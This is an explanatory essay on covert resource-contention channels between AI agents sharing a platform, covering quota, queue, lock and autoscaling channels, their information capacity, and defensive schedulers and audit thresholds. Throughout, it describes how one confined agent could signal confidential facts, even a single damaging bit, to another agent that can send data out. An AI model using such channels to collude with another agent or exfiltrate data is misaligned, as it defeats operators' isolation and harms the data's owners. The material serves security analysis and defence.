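# Resource-contention channels in AI agent orchestration platforms

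## How agent platforms share resources, and how sharing can carry a signal

An agent orchestration platform is software that starts AI agents, gives them tasks and tools, and schedules their access to models, machines and data. An AI agent here is a language model running in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a shell command, and other software carries it out and returns the result to the model. One platform may run many agents at once, and its operator may want to isolate some of them from each other, for instance because they work for different customers.

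Agent platforms usually keep two agents apart by preventing them from messaging each other or opening each other's files. The agents still share resources, such as a quota of model requests or a pool of machines. When one agent uses more, the other gets less or waits longer. If the first agent can cause this effect at will and the second can detect it, the first can use it to send a message. This is a resource-contention channel. Computer scientists have studied such channels in ordinary operating systems since the early 1970s. The account below draws on that research and on descriptions of how current platforms are built, but neither includes measurements of AI agents signalling to each other.

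In the running example, Agent A reads a company's confidential contracts and summarizes them. Agent B does web research on the same platform and can send its results outside the company. The operator gives each agent its own sandbox (a closed environment for running code) and its own credentials, and forbids messages between them. Can A still change what B observes by using resources it is allowed to use?

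### The parts of a platform

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that splits an agent into a session, which logs everything that has happened; a harness, which runs the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls; and a sandbox, where the model's code runs. An orchestration layer pulls pending events from the log so the model can start work, and the service creates a sandbox container only when the agent needs one. Credentials stay outside the sandbox; for custom tools, a proxy fetches them from a vault and makes the outside call. In a design like this, much of what A does passes through services outside its sandbox.

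Work reaches an agent through a queue. In LangChain's *Agent Server*, a commercial product for running agents, a client's request goes to an API server, which adds a pending job (a "run") to the queue. A worker process leases the run (claims it exclusively for a limited time), executes the agent's code and saves snapshots of the agent's state along the way. When the run ends, the worker frees the slot it occupied. Each worker handles ten runs at once by default, and LangChain's *Configure LangSmith Agent Server for scale* gives the number of available slots as the number of workers times the runs each can hold.

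Suppose A and B share a pool with one worker, and A may split its task into sub-tasks that each become a run. B's next run starts at once if A fills nine of the worker's ten slots, but if A fills all ten, B's run must wait until one of A's ends. Even a run that starts at once may be slowed by A's load, since LangChain warns that workers fetch runs greedily and that too high a limit per worker can lengthen run times when traffic comes in bursts.

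Agents often reach the model through a gateway. *HiveMind* (2026) describes one that accepts ordinary model requests from all the agents on a machine, passes them through five scheduling layers and forwards them to the model provider. The provider also has its own limit. In *AGENTREL08-BP03 Architect agent systems with resource isolation and contention mitigation*, AWS tells customers that all agents in an account draw on the same model capacity, and that without quota management one agent's overuse leads to throttling for every agent. AWS offers this as reliability advice, but it also means that B's request may fail because of how much capacity A has just used.

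LangChain's product also keeps agents' runs, snapshots and long-term memory in PostgreSQL, a database program, and uses Redis, a fast in-memory store, to wake workers and pass on cancellations. By default each deployment gets its own PostgreSQL server, but LangChain's *LangSmith components and Helm charts* says several deployments can share one server, each with a separate database. Agents working on the same project may also share files.

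The autoscaler in LangChain's *LangSmith data plane* adds and removes containers as demand changes. It targets 75% processor use, 75% memory use and ten pending runs per container, and uses whichever target requires the most containers. With one container and twenty pending runs, it starts a second. Before removing a container, it waits thirty minutes and recalculates.

Finally, the platform records its resource use in what is called resource telemetry. LangChain's *control plane* logs the number of running copies, the pending and active runs, the database load and the number of API errors. These records are useful to a defender because A could affect B through several of the quantities they track. An agent with permission to read them could see the load directly instead of inferring it from its own delays.

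### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) is the classic statement of the difficulty. It describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The program needs the data to do its work, and the customer wants to be sure that it passes nothing back to the program's owner. Constraining the program in this way is called confinement. Lampson observed that a program that does its job badly leaves evidence in its output, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign the customer can see. In the running example, A is the program and B is a process that the program's owner controls.

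Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing to a file that the program's owner can read. Others, such as the bill, involve no message in the ordinary sense. The owner must receive a copy of the bill, so the program can encode data in the amount it charges. Lampson estimated that restricting the bill's form cuts this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes stronger measures. The equivalent on an agent platform would be a usage report that shows B how much A has consumed.

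File interlocks can also carry a signal. Many systems refuse to let one program write a file while another is reading it. A program with read-only permission can therefore signal one bit by holding a file open or leaving it closed, and a second program can read that bit by trying to open the file for writing. The file's contents don't change. Lampson's version uses three files, one to carry the bit and two for the programs to indicate that a bit is ready and that it has arrived.

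The last channel is system load. A program can vary how much it computes relative to how much it reads and writes, and another program running at the same time can observe the machine speeding up or slowing down. Other users' activity makes this channel noisy, but Lampson argued that codes from information theory can still get a message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly, as long as the effect is not zero.

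Lampson did think confinement was possible, though not without drawbacks. His simplest rule, total isolation, forbids the confined program to call any other program. He rejected it as impractical because even innocuous requests to the operating system can leak information. To close the interlock channel, the system gives the confined program a private copy of any file it is reading when someone else wants to write to that file, so the writer cannot detect the read. For the bill and the system load, Lampson proposed that the customer specify both in advance and that the operating system make the program match them, if necessary by slowing it down or generating spurious disk traffic. A less demanding approach is to tolerate some leakage but limit the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information with arbitrarily few errors.

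Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, doubts that limiting a channel's capacity protects much when the confined programs are AI agents. Agents with enough common knowledge could use a tiny capacity to send the single most damaging fact, such as whether a person has a particular diagnosis. If one bit can do the harm, a low limit on bits per second gives little assurance. The argument is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiment.

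### Covert, side, storage and timing channels

In a covert channel, a sender and a receiver cooperate. NIST's *covert timing channel*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines one type as a system feature that lets one party signal another by varying its own use of a resource, which changes the response time the other observes. A side channel has no sender; instead, an attacker infers a secret from incidental effects such as execution time or memory use, according to the definition in NIST's *side channel*.

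If B's jobs wait longer whenever A receives a large contract, B can learn something about A's workload even though A is only doing its work. If A starts needless jobs to make B wait, the channel is covert. B's observations can be identical in both cases, but the difference matters to anyone searching the telemetry because needless jobs, unlike honest work, may look odd in A's records.

The other distinction concerns what the receiver reads. UC Davis' *Lecture 21, May 18, 2026* (2026), from a course on information security, defines a storage channel as one that uses an attribute of a shared resource, such as free disk space, and a timing channel as one that uses the timing or order of accesses to it. A lock error is therefore a storage signal, and a long wait is a timing signal. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US Department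 of Defense's programme for evaluating secure computers, keeps the distinction for consistency with the official criteria but says that the two have no fundamental difference in theory. For example, when a model quota runs out, the gateway may refuse B's request, in which case B reads a state, or hold it until the quota refills, in which case B reads a delay. Both responses depend on the same underlying quantity.

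(Older texts use the words differently. Lampson kept "covert" for effects like system load and classed the file interlock as storage. The broader usage, in which storage and timing channels are both covert, is the one followed here.)

### Kemmerer's conditions

Lampson gave examples, and doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) describes a systematic search, but doesn't guarantee that it will find every channel. The analyst draws a table with a row for each attribute of something that more than one process can reach, and a column for each operation the system offers. Attributes have to be fine-grained, since one process may be able to learn only whether a file is locked while another can see only its size. The analyst marks every cell where the operation reads or changes the attribute,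 then adds indirect reads, where an operation reads something that depends on another attribute. Any row with both a read and a change is a candidate channel.

A candidate becomes a storage channel only if it meets four conditions:

1. The sender and the receiver have access to the same attribute of a shared resource.
2. The sender can make the attribute change.
3. The receiver can detect the change.
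4. Some mechanism starts the exchange and keeps its events in the right order.

For a timing channel, both parties also need a time reference, such as a clock, and the sender must be able to alter how long the receiver takes to detect a change. Kemmerer adds that a channel matters only between parties who are not allowed to communicate directly. For example, a channel based on queueing delays doesn't matter if A and B may both write to a common folder.

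He tried the method on a toy file system with eight operations. Of five candidate attributes, two remained as potential storage channels: whether a file is locked, and which processes have it open. In the second channel, a process with permission only to read the file sends a bit by opening it or leaving it alone. A process with permission only to write receives the bit by trying to lock the file, which succeeds or fails depending on whether the first process has it open. The bit passes even though the sender can't write to the file and the receiver can't read it.

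The table below applies the conditions to A and B.

| Shared resource | Common attribute | What A changes | What B observes | Natural time scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Quota left on a common account | How many requests or tokens it uses | A refusal, a delay or a smaller remaining allowance | The refill period, often about a minute |
| Job queue | Free worker slots | How many runs it submits, and how long they last | The wait before its own run starts | The length of a run, from seconds to hours |
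| File lock | Whether the file is in use | Whether it holds the file open | Success or failure of its own attempt | One file operation, often milliseconds |
| Database row | A stored value, or a lock on the row | The value, or how long it holds the lock | A new value, or a wait on its own update | One transaction for a lock; a value lasts until someone changes it |
| Autoscaling | Number of running containers | The load it creates | Start-up delays, then faster service | Minutes upward; LangChain's autoscaler waits 30 minutes before scaling down |

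Only the thirty-minute figure comes from a documented product. The other time scales are rough estimates based on how such systems usually work, but they are enough to show how much the channels would differ in speed. A lock can change many times a second, while LangChain's autoscaler takes at least half an hour to scale up and back down.

Whether the first three conditions hold depends largely on which resources the operator has set up to be shared. If A and B run as separate LangChain deployments with the default settings, each has its own workers and database server, so the table's queue and database entries fail the first condition. If both deployments use one database server, they still share no database rows, but they compete for the server's processor and disk. In either setup, they may also draw on the same model quota. The fourth condition is harder to check from documentation. Kemmerer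 says that finding a workable scenario takes imagination and insight into the particular system. This condition is the most open to doubt for two AI agents that never had a chance to agree on a code.

### Why sandboxes and permissions leave these effects in place

A sandbox limits what the code inside it can reach, and permissions determine which objects an agent may read or write. Neither controls how long a permitted request will take, or whether a shared resource will have run out by the time the request arrives. Kemmerer explains that access control governs data objects, whereas covert channels use things that designers do not think of as holding data, such as locks, busy flags and the passing of time. Agents A and B are both allowed to make their model requests, but they are linked because the gateway, which is outside both sandboxes, must serve them from one quota.

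*ToolSched* (2026), a study of how to schedule several agents on one computer, describes an everyday case of this. By default, an agent in one container does not know that agents exist in other containers, but its commands can still fail or slow down when another agent's heavy job, such as compiling a program, takes up the machine. The paper treats this as an efficiency problem and adds that an agent that does not understand the failure may keep retrying, which makes the contention worse. Those retries would be noise for anyone trying to signal through the load.

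Separating one resource often leaves another shared. The AWS guidance recommends separate runtime environments for high-priority and background agents, describing them as pools that "physically can't interfere with each other". This applies to where the agents execute, but as the guidance goes on to discuss, both pools still draw model capacity from the same account.

Gligor's distinction between two kinds of channel is useful for sorting those that remain. The first kind comes from a particular design choice. For example, Unix does not delete a directory that contains files, so a process that tries to delete one can detect whether another process has put something there. An operating system that permits the deletion has no such channel. On an agent platform, an error message that shows B exactly how much of a common quota is left would be a design choice of this sort, and the operator could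 reword the message. The second kind appears under any specification as long as processes share processors, memory or I/O devices. B's wait for a worker is of this kind, because hiding the reason for the wait does not shorten it.

Designers of systems for agents have reached the same view. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposal for an operating system that confines AI agents, prohibits raw byte streams between them but acknowledges that it cannot eliminate covert channels completely, because an agent can still choose whether and when to make a permitted call. It aims to limit the remaining channels to slow ones that an operator can model and monitor. Gligor's guide describes a more thorough remedy for some channels, dividing the resource in advance instead of sharing it on demand, but warns that this may reduce performance.

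## How much information a contention channel can carry, in theory

An operator who cannot remove every channel will want to know how fast the remaining ones can carry information. The usual measure is capacity, the maximum rate at which a channel can carry information reliably. It comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication and applies wherever one party can influence what another observes. The theory gives exact answers for idealized channels. The delays and error rates in the A-and-B examples below are assumptions, not measurements from an agent platform.

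### One signal a minute

Suppose Agents A and B share a model quota that refills every minute. Each minute, A either uses up the quota to send a 1 or leaves it alone to send a 0. B then makes a request and notes whether the gateway refuses it. Other agents use the quota too, so B sometimes reads the wrong bit. For simplicity, assume that B misreads 0s and 1s with the same probability p, and that errors in different minutes are independent.

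Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a yes-or-no event with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. What B learns from a signal is the amount by which it reduces B's uncertainty about what A sent. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, define the capacity per use as the largest value this reduction can take when the sender is free to choose how often to send each symbol.

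If A sends 0s and 1s equally often, B starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. After the observation B is right with probability 1 − p and wrong with probability p, so H(p) bits of uncertainty remain, and B has learned 1 − H(p). A can't improve on this by favouring one symbol. To see why, count the same information from the other end, as the uncertainty of B's observation minus the part that noise contributes. Noise contributes H(p) whatever A does, and a yes-or-no observation can't hold more than 1 bit. With one signal every T seconds, the capacity in bits per second is therefore

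C = (1 − H(p)) / T

For T = 60 and p = 0.1, H(p) is about 0.469. That leaves 0.531 bits a minute, or about 32 bits an hour.

Without errors, the channel would carry 60 bits an hour. B misreads only about six signals an hour, but the capacity falls by 28 bits because B doesn't know which six are wrong, and the message needs enough redundancy to correct them. The capacity is 11 bits an hour at p = 0.25 and zero at p = 0.5, where B's readings are no better than guesses.

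Capacity is an upper limit, and a real sender may fall well short of it, because getting close to 32 bits an hour with very few errors takes long, carefully designed codes. A crude method is to send each bit several times and take the majority value. Sending each bit three times delivers 20 bits an hour with about 3% of them wrong, and sending each five times delivers 12 with about 1% wrong.

The assumption of equal errors is also doubtful for a quota. If A has used up the quota, the gateway refuses B whatever the other agents do, but if A holds back, another agent may use it up instead. Moskowitz and Kang analyse a database with the same asymmetry. An update goes through only if every user with a vote agrees, so the sender can always send a 1 by voting against it, while a 0 arrives only if none of the n other users votes against it. If each of them votes against it with probability p, a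 0 arrives with probability (1 − p)^n. One-sided errors reduce capacity less than equal errors do. If B misreads one 0 in ten and never misreads a 1, the standard formula for such a channel gives about 46 bits an hour instead of 32. But capacity falls as the number of other users grows. With thirteen of them, each voting against the update one time in ten, a 0 gets through only a quarter of the time and the capacity drops to about 0.15 bits per attempt.

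Errors are also unlikely to be independent. Another agent's long job might cause errors for several minutes in a row. Errors that come in runs are more predictable than scattered ones, so the capacity can be higher than the formula gives for the same average error rate. An operator who puts the measured average p into the formula may therefore underestimate the channel's capacity.

### Signals of different lengths

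In a timing channel the symbols themselves usually take different amounts of time. Suppose A can make B wait either one second or two, and B can always tell which. How many different messages fit into t seconds? Call the number N(t). Every message starts either with a one-second wait, which leaves t − 1 seconds for the rest, or with a two-second wait, which leaves t − 2. So

N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2)

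The number of possible messages follows the Fibonacci rule. One message is possible in one second, two in two seconds, three in three, five in four, and 89 in ten. For large t, the number possible in t seconds grows like x^t. Substituting this into the rule gives 1 = x⁻¹ + x⁻², so x is about 1.618. Choosing among N messages conveys log₂ N bits, so the capacity is log₂ x, about 0.69 bits per second.

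The same counting works for any set of noiseless symbols that the sender can use in any order. If their lengths are t₁, t₂ and so on, the capacity is the value of C for which

2^(−C t₁) + 2^(−C t₂) + … = 1

Using the two waits equally often would give 1 bit per 1.5 seconds, or 0.67 bits a second. The sender does slightly better by using the short wait about 62% of the time. Each symbol then carries a little less than 1 bit, but the average symbol takes only 1.38 seconds.

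Gligor recommends a more general version of this method, due to Jonathan Millen, for channels where the time a symbol takes also depends on the previous symbol. He applies it to two channels in Secure Xenix, a version of Unix, on an IBM PS/2. In the first, one process signals to another by filling up the system's table of files in use, and the capacity is 47.63 bits a second. The second is the directory-deletion channel described earlier, which has a capacity of only 0.512 bits a second, mostly because one outcome of the deletion call took about three seconds. Gligor also gives a shortcut for approximating capacity, which assumes equal numbers of 0s and 1s. It gives 47.28 and 0.572 bits a second, the same orders of magnitude as the full calculation. But the estimate for the directory-deletion channel is higher than its capacity, which is impossible if both calculations use the same timings,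 so the guide must contain a mistake or a change of data.

These estimates assume no noise, no other active processes, and no time spent on synchronization. Gligor reports that other processes can cut a channel's rate by up to about 75%, but he wants analysts to ignore this, because an attacker may get to use the machine when it is quiet. The same reasoning would credit the quota channel with 60 bits an hour, not 32. (Job queues need a different model, since each wait depends on the jobs already in line.)

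### The Orange Book's thresholds

The best-known answer to how much capacity is too much comes from the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* of 1985, known as the Orange Book. The Department used it to grade computer systems, including those that hold data at several levels of secrecy. Gligor's 1993 guide explains how to apply the part about covert channels. Both use "bandwidth" to mean capacity in the information-theoretic sense. Moskowitz and Kang object to this because bandwidth already means the range of frequencies in a signal, and capacity depends on that range.

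| Capacity in bits per second | Orange Book, 1985 | Gligor's guide, 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | "High"; a system with classified data should not have such channels | Inappropriate in a secure system |
| 1 to 100 | Removal may be impractical; the system should be able to audit use | Remove if possible; otherwise slow to 1 or less, and audit |
| 0.1 to 1 | Acceptable in most settings, but the system should be able to audit use | Remove if possible; otherwise audit |
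| Below 0.1 | No advice to audit | Disregard |

One hundred bits a second was roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. The Department thought it odd to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a terminal could display it. It accepted slow channels because they were often built deep into the design, and removing them could greatly reduce performance.

These thresholds were advice, and the Department mainly required builders to analyze the channels. For class B2, the lowest class with rules on covert channels, a builder had to search thoroughly for storage channels and determine the maximum rate of each, by measurement or by an engineering estimate. Class B3 extended the search to timing channels, and A1, the highest class, required formal methods. Builders also had to make the system able to audit the events that a storage channel would use, though, as Gligor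 points out, nobody had to turn the auditing on. They had to document the trade-offs, disclose the rates of known storage channels that the audit could not detect, and test whatever they had done to slow channels down.

Gligor acknowledges that no specific policy justifies the values 0.1 and 1. The threat posed by a given rate depends on the data, and he gives two examples. In the first, a system holds 10,000 satellite images of about two million bits each and leaks 10,000 bits a second. He considers this threat negligible, even though the rate is a hundred times the "high" threshold, because an hour's leakage amounts to 18 images, less than 0.2% of the collection. In the second, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits a second leaks a whole key in under 11 minutes, so he suggests a limit of 0.002 bits a second, which makes leaking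 a key take at least eight hours.

Even without noise, the quota channel carries only about 0.017 bits a second, a sixth of the general threshold of 0.1 bits a second below which Gligor's guide would disregard a channel. But at 32 bits an hour it could carry one of his keys in two hours. A and B might also have several such channels at once. Gligor approximates the combined capacity of multiple channels by adding their rates, and seven noiseless channels of this kind would exceed the threshold. The Orange Book did not require builders to consider such combinations.

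Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, argued that many applications should tolerate no compromise, not even through low-bandwidth channels.

### Why short messages escape the measure

Capacity is a long-run rate, so a channel with zero capacity can still deliver a short message. Moskowitz and Kang give the example of a noiseless channel whose first bit takes one clock tick, with each later bit taking twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 2^n − 1 ticks, so the rate, n/(2^n − 1) bits per tick, tends to zero as n grows, and the capacity is zero. Yet the channel delivers a 4-bit message in 15 ticks without errors. Another of their zero-capacity channels transmits 100 bits perfectly in the first tick and only noise after that.

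Agents could easily produce channels of the second kind. If A's task lasts ten minutes, A can signal to B only until the task ends, so a long-run rate is the wrong measure. Gligor calls such channels transient. He says that capacity calculations normally apply only to channels that can continue indefinitely, but that an analyst has to consider a transient channel if it can leak a lot of data before it closes.

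Moskowitz and Kang propose supplementing capacity with a "small message criterion". The system's owner decides what short leak would be tolerable by setting limits on the message's length in bits, the time it takes, and the fidelity with which it arrives. They suggest tightening these limits when the data become more sensitive.

In the quota channel with p = 0.1, B receives one bit per minute with 90% fidelity. If A repeats the bit and B takes the majority value, the fidelity rises to 97% after three minutes and 99% after five. An operator might accept a leak of 32 bits an hour from a large archive of contracts, but still be alarmed to hear that B could use the same channel to learn within five minutes, with near certainty, whether the archive contains a merger agreement.

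At least some current work on AI agents still measures covert channels by their capacity. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a filter for the messages, images and audio that an agent sends out. The filter gives each destination a budget of suspected covert bits that refills at a fixed rate, and Metere judges it by how much information his own test encoders can still get through. This is a vendor's evaluation of its own product, and it concerns hidden content rather than contention. Metere concedes that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message. He aims to make it infeasible to leak a key, a credential or a customer record at a useful rate. That aim makes sense for secrets of that size, but it offers little protection when a single yes or no could do harm.

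### When the agents choose what to send

The yes-or-no case is the one behind Schroeder de Witt's argument about strategic confinement, outlined earlier. The argument needs four premises:

1. Some channel remains between the agents, and the operator can at best limit its capacity.
2. The agents are strategic, meaning that each can reason about what a signal will lead the other to do.
3. They have enough knowledge in common for the same fact about the confidential data to stand out to both of them.
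4. That fact takes very few bits to state, and its disclosure does much of the possible harm.

If all four hold, A and B don't have to spend any capacity on agreeing what to talk about. Both can work out which question matters most, and the channel has to carry only the answer. (Whether real agents could settle on a question, or a code, through shared focal points is a separate empirical matter.)

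The bit may also coordinate actions, as well as inform. Schroeder de Witt draws on game theory, where several combinations of actions can each be stable, meaning that no player gains by changing their own action alone. The players need to arrive at the same combination, and Robert Aumann showed in 1974 how a small signal can bring this about. If A and B both understand what each should do when the answer is yes, a single bit can trigger the whole joint action. They already shared almost all of the content before A sent anything, so limiting what passes through the channel doesn't affect it.

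Schroeder de Witt accepts that this is only data compression with a shared codebook, which Shannon's theory has always allowed for. He argues that the limit on bits still holds but no longer implies a limit on harm, because the agents use their few bits where they do the most damage. He also grants that an existing field, quantitative information flow, weighs leaks by their value to an attacker instead of counting bits. He claims that the application to confinement is new, because there the agents may select the valuable fact themselves.

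His contrast with ordinary software seems overdrawn, though. He writes that a conventional program has no reason to prefer leaking a credit score over an arbitrary fragment of the record. But the classic worry was about Trojan horses, programs written to leak, and whoever wrote one could pick the most damaging fact in advance, such as Gligor's encryption keys. With AI agents, nobody has to choose beforehand. An agent could read a contract its designers never saw and decide for itself which clause is worth leaking. That makes the list of facts an operator must worry about much longer and much harder to write down.

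According to Schroeder de Witt, for a limit on leakage to also limit harm, the operator has to establish at least one of three things: that the sender is not strategic, that the agents lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful fact, or that the remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

It would be hard to show that a capable agent is not strategic, since planning and anticipating others are among the abilities that make it useful. It would also be hard to show that the agents lack shared knowledge, particularly if A and B run on the same model. That leaves the capacity condition, which looks the most technical and so the most promising. Capacity here must mean the total information that can pass while the agents run together, because even a very slow channel eventually delivers a bit. Some harmful facts have far less than 1 bit of entropy.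 If one patient in a thousand has a certain diagnosis, whether a particular patient has it has an entropy of about 0.011 bits, and a single use of the quota channel can carry nearly fifty times that.

Meeting the capacity condition may not be enough. Suppose the archive is equally likely to contain a merger agreement or not, so that the fact has 1 bit of entropy, and suppose A can signal only once, with a 10% chance of error. The capacity is 0.53 bits, which meets the condition, but B will still guess correctly nine times out of ten, and for many secrets that is as harmful as certainty. Elsewhere in the paper, Schroeder de Witt states a stricter requirement, that the channel carry almost no information about the harmful fact. An operator should use this version, which, as he says, amounts to removing the channel.

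The argument is much weaker when the harm is spread over many bits. If a competitor would profit only from the full text of the contracts, and that text is a megabyte long, the quota channel would need about 29 years to transmit it. Compression might shorten that to several years. The old reasoning works in this case, and halving the capacity halves the damage A can do in a given time. Schroeder de Witt agrees that ordinary capacity reduction often suffices in such cases. A single archive can present both problems. Slowing the channel may protect the text but leave the existence of the merger exposed.

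The paper offers only second-hand evidence. An appendix cites studies in which language models converge on the same conventions in coordination games, and others in which they show some ability to hide messages in text. These make the premises about strategy and shared knowledge more plausible, but mostly for models that exchange words or moves, not signals through a shared load. Some of the cited work is preliminary, including an unpublished anonymous manuscript. Schroeder de Witt also notes that coordination between independent agents seems to depend on shared artefacts, repeated interaction and common knowledge, which two agents on a platform may not have.

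He concludes that designers who can't confine agents may still need to limit the harm those agents can do. In the running example, the operator could have a person approve whatever B sends out of the company. That might stop B from using the bit it received in a conspicuous way, but B could still pass the bit on in an innocent-looking report.

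## What queueing theory says about job queues and schedulers

The formulas above don't apply directly to job queues, where each job's wait depends on the jobs already in line. Queueing theory has exact results for this case, but mostly for a simple queue with one worker, equal time slots, and jobs that each take one slot.

### How A's jobs lengthen B's wait

Suppose the worker takes jobs in order of arrival, and one old job is already waiting. B submits a job in slot 1 and another in slot 3. During slots 1 and 2, A submits up to one job per slot. If both agents submit in the same slot, B's job goes first. The worker then runs the jobs in this order:

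| Slot | A submits no jobs | A submits one job | A submits two jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old job | Old job | Old job |
| 2 | B's first | B's first | B's first |
| 3 | B's second | A's job | A's first |
| 4 | | B's second | A's second |
| 5 | | | B's second |

B's first job always runs in slot 2. Its second runs in slot 3, 4 or 5, depending on whether A submitted zero, one or two jobs. B can therefore count A's jobs, but it can't tell whether a single job arrived in slot 1 or slot 2, because either way B's second job is delayed by one slot.

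Without the old job, the queue would have been empty. The worker would have run B's first job in slot 1 and A's single job in slot 2, and been free for B's second job in slot 3. B would have seen no difference between one job from A and none. To count A's jobs reliably, B needs the queue to stay busy and may have to submit extra jobs to keep it that way.

### The capacity of a shared queue

Ghassami and Kiyavash (2017), in *A Covert Queueing Channel in FCFS Schedulers*, proved that the capacity of this channel is 0.8114 bits per slot. They assume that A and B have agreed in advance on a code and on when B will submit its jobs, that nobody else uses the queue, and that the queue is stable, meaning the backlog doesn't grow without limit.

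Keeping the queue stable limits how much B can learn about A's jobs. If B submitted a job in every slot, it would notice every job of A's, but B's jobs alone would take up all of the worker's time, so each job from A would permanently add to the backlog. If B submits less often, A has room to send jobs, but B learns only the total A sent between B's own submissions.

A simple scheme is close to optimal. B submits a job in every second slot, which takes up half of the worker's time. Between B's jobs, A submits zero, one or two jobs with equal probability, which takes up the other half on average. Each pair of slots carries log₂ 3 bits, or 0.79 bits per slot. In the optimal scheme, B submits in every slot for about 18% of the time and in every second slot for the rest, while A submits slightly fewer jobs to make room.

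The channel's capacity in bits per second depends on how long jobs take. One-minute jobs give about 49 bits an hour, and ten-minute jobs about 5. If jobs take longer than about eight seconds, the capacity falls below 0.1 bits a second, which is low enough to disregard under Gligor's guide. The channel also reaches this capacity only when the worker is busy nearly all the time. At that load everyone waits a long time, and honest users would probably notice.

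A third user makes the channel noisier, since B counts everyone's jobs together. Ghassami and Kiyavash let this user submit a job in each slot with a fixed probability r. If B's own jobs are τ slots apart, B's count is the number of jobs A submitted plus the number the third user submitted, which is binomial with τ trials and probability r. The third user also takes up some of the worker's time, so A and B have to submit fewer jobs between them. When B submits in every second slot and the third user takes a tenth of the worker's time, their formula gives about 0.52 bits per slot, compared with 0.79 without a third user.

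### When job lengths vary

An agent's runs vary in length. *Bits through queues* (Anantharam and Verdú, 1996) analyses a queue with random service times, where the sender encodes a message in the gaps between its own jobs and the receiver sees when each of those jobs finishes. On an agent platform, this would fit a case where B can watch A's jobs finish, perhaps on a shared dashboard, instead of seeing only its own delays.

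The random service times add noise to the gaps. The noise is worst when service times follow an exponential distribution, in which the time a job has already run doesn't help predict how much longer it will take. The capacity is then 1/e nats, or about 0.53 bits, per average service time. Every other distribution with the same average allows at least as much, and telling the sender when its jobs finish doesn't raise the capacity in the exponential case. For jobs that average one minute, that capacity is about 32 bits an hour, nearly the same as for the quota channel with 10% errors.

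This channel works without a saturated worker. *Timing Capacity of Queues with Random Arrival* restates the result for a chosen arrival rate: if λ jobs arrive per second and the worker can handle μ, the capacity is λ ln(μ/λ) nats per second. Capacity is highest at λ = μ/e, when the worker is busy about 37% of the time. Sundaresan and Verdú showed in *Robust decoding for timing channels* that the receiver can achieve the same rate without knowing the true distribution of job lengths. It can decode as if the distribution were exponential, as long as the statistics of job lengths don't change over time.

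### Why a scheduler that never idles links the agents' waits

A work-conserving scheduler never leaves a worker idle while a job is waiting. This avoids waste, but when two agents, A and B, share a worker, at least one agent's wait must depend on the other's jobs. Suppose A and B each submit one job to an idle worker in the same slot. The worker can run only one of them. If B's job waits, it waits because of A, since it would otherwise have run at once. To hide this, the scheduler would have to make B wait even when A submits nothing, which would leave the worker idle while B's job is in the queue. The same reasoning applies to A if A's job waits.

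The argument shows that at least one agent's wait depends on the other's load, but not that both do. If the scheduler always runs B's jobs first and can interrupt A's, then A's load never delays B. A can still detect B's load, but this is harmless in the running example because only A has secrets. *Mitigating Timing Side Channel in Shared Schedulers* (Kadloor, Kiyavash and Venkitasubramaniam, 2013) excludes this solution by assuming that the scheduler doesn't know which user is malicious and must treat them alike. An operator who knows which agents read confidential data could use it.

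*Packet scheduling with optional client privacy* (Beams, Kannan and Angel, 2021) presents a scheduler for network switches that works in a similar way, and tests it in a simulator. Clients that ask for privacy get only the slots that other clients leave unused. The scheduler gives each of these slots to a random private client, whether or not that client has anything to send. A private client's traffic therefore doesn't affect anyone else's, but its own packets take longer. An agent platform could copy this only if it could pause A's runs, because otherwise an hour-long run could delay B by an hour.

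### Leakage and delay under different policies

Round robin gives each user a separate queue and serves the queues in turn, skipping any that are empty. A can't put a long backlog ahead of B's job, because at most one of A's jobs runs before each of B's. But A can still send B information by delaying B's jobs. B always keeps a job waiting, and its next job finishes after one slot if A has sent nothing, or after two if A has sent a job. This is the earlier example of one-second and two-second waits, with slots in place of seconds. *A Covert Queueing Channel in Round Robin Schedulers* (Ghassami, Yekkehkhany and Kiyavash, 2017) puts the channel's capacity at 0.6942 bits per slot, so switching from first-come-first-served to round robin cuts the capacity by only about 14%.

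With fixed time slots, the scheduler might give A the odd slots and B the even ones, and leave a slot idle if its owner has no job. B's wait then doesn't depend on A, so the capacity is zero.

Most other comparisons concern side channels, where A is honest and B is trying to learn when A submits jobs. *Quantifying the Information Leakage in Timing Side Channels in Deterministic Work-Conserving Schedulers* (Gong and Kiyavash, 2014) calculates how much of the information in A's job pattern the best possible observer could get. If the scheduler always serves the longest queue, B can learn the whole pattern at any load by keeping exactly one job waiting. First-come-first-served reveals everything when A submits jobs only rarely, because B can probe in almost every slot. When A takes half of the worker's time, it reveals 75% of the information, according to the paper's formula. Round robin also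 reveals everything at low load.

They also examined a compromise that reserves alternate slots for each user but lends a slot to the other user when its owner has no job. At low load this leaks half of A's pattern, since B learns about A only from the slots reserved for A. They proved that no deterministic work-conserving scheduler can leak less at low load, again assuming that the scheduler can't tell the users apart. Low load is common; they cite studies that found average server use in data centres of 5% to 20%.

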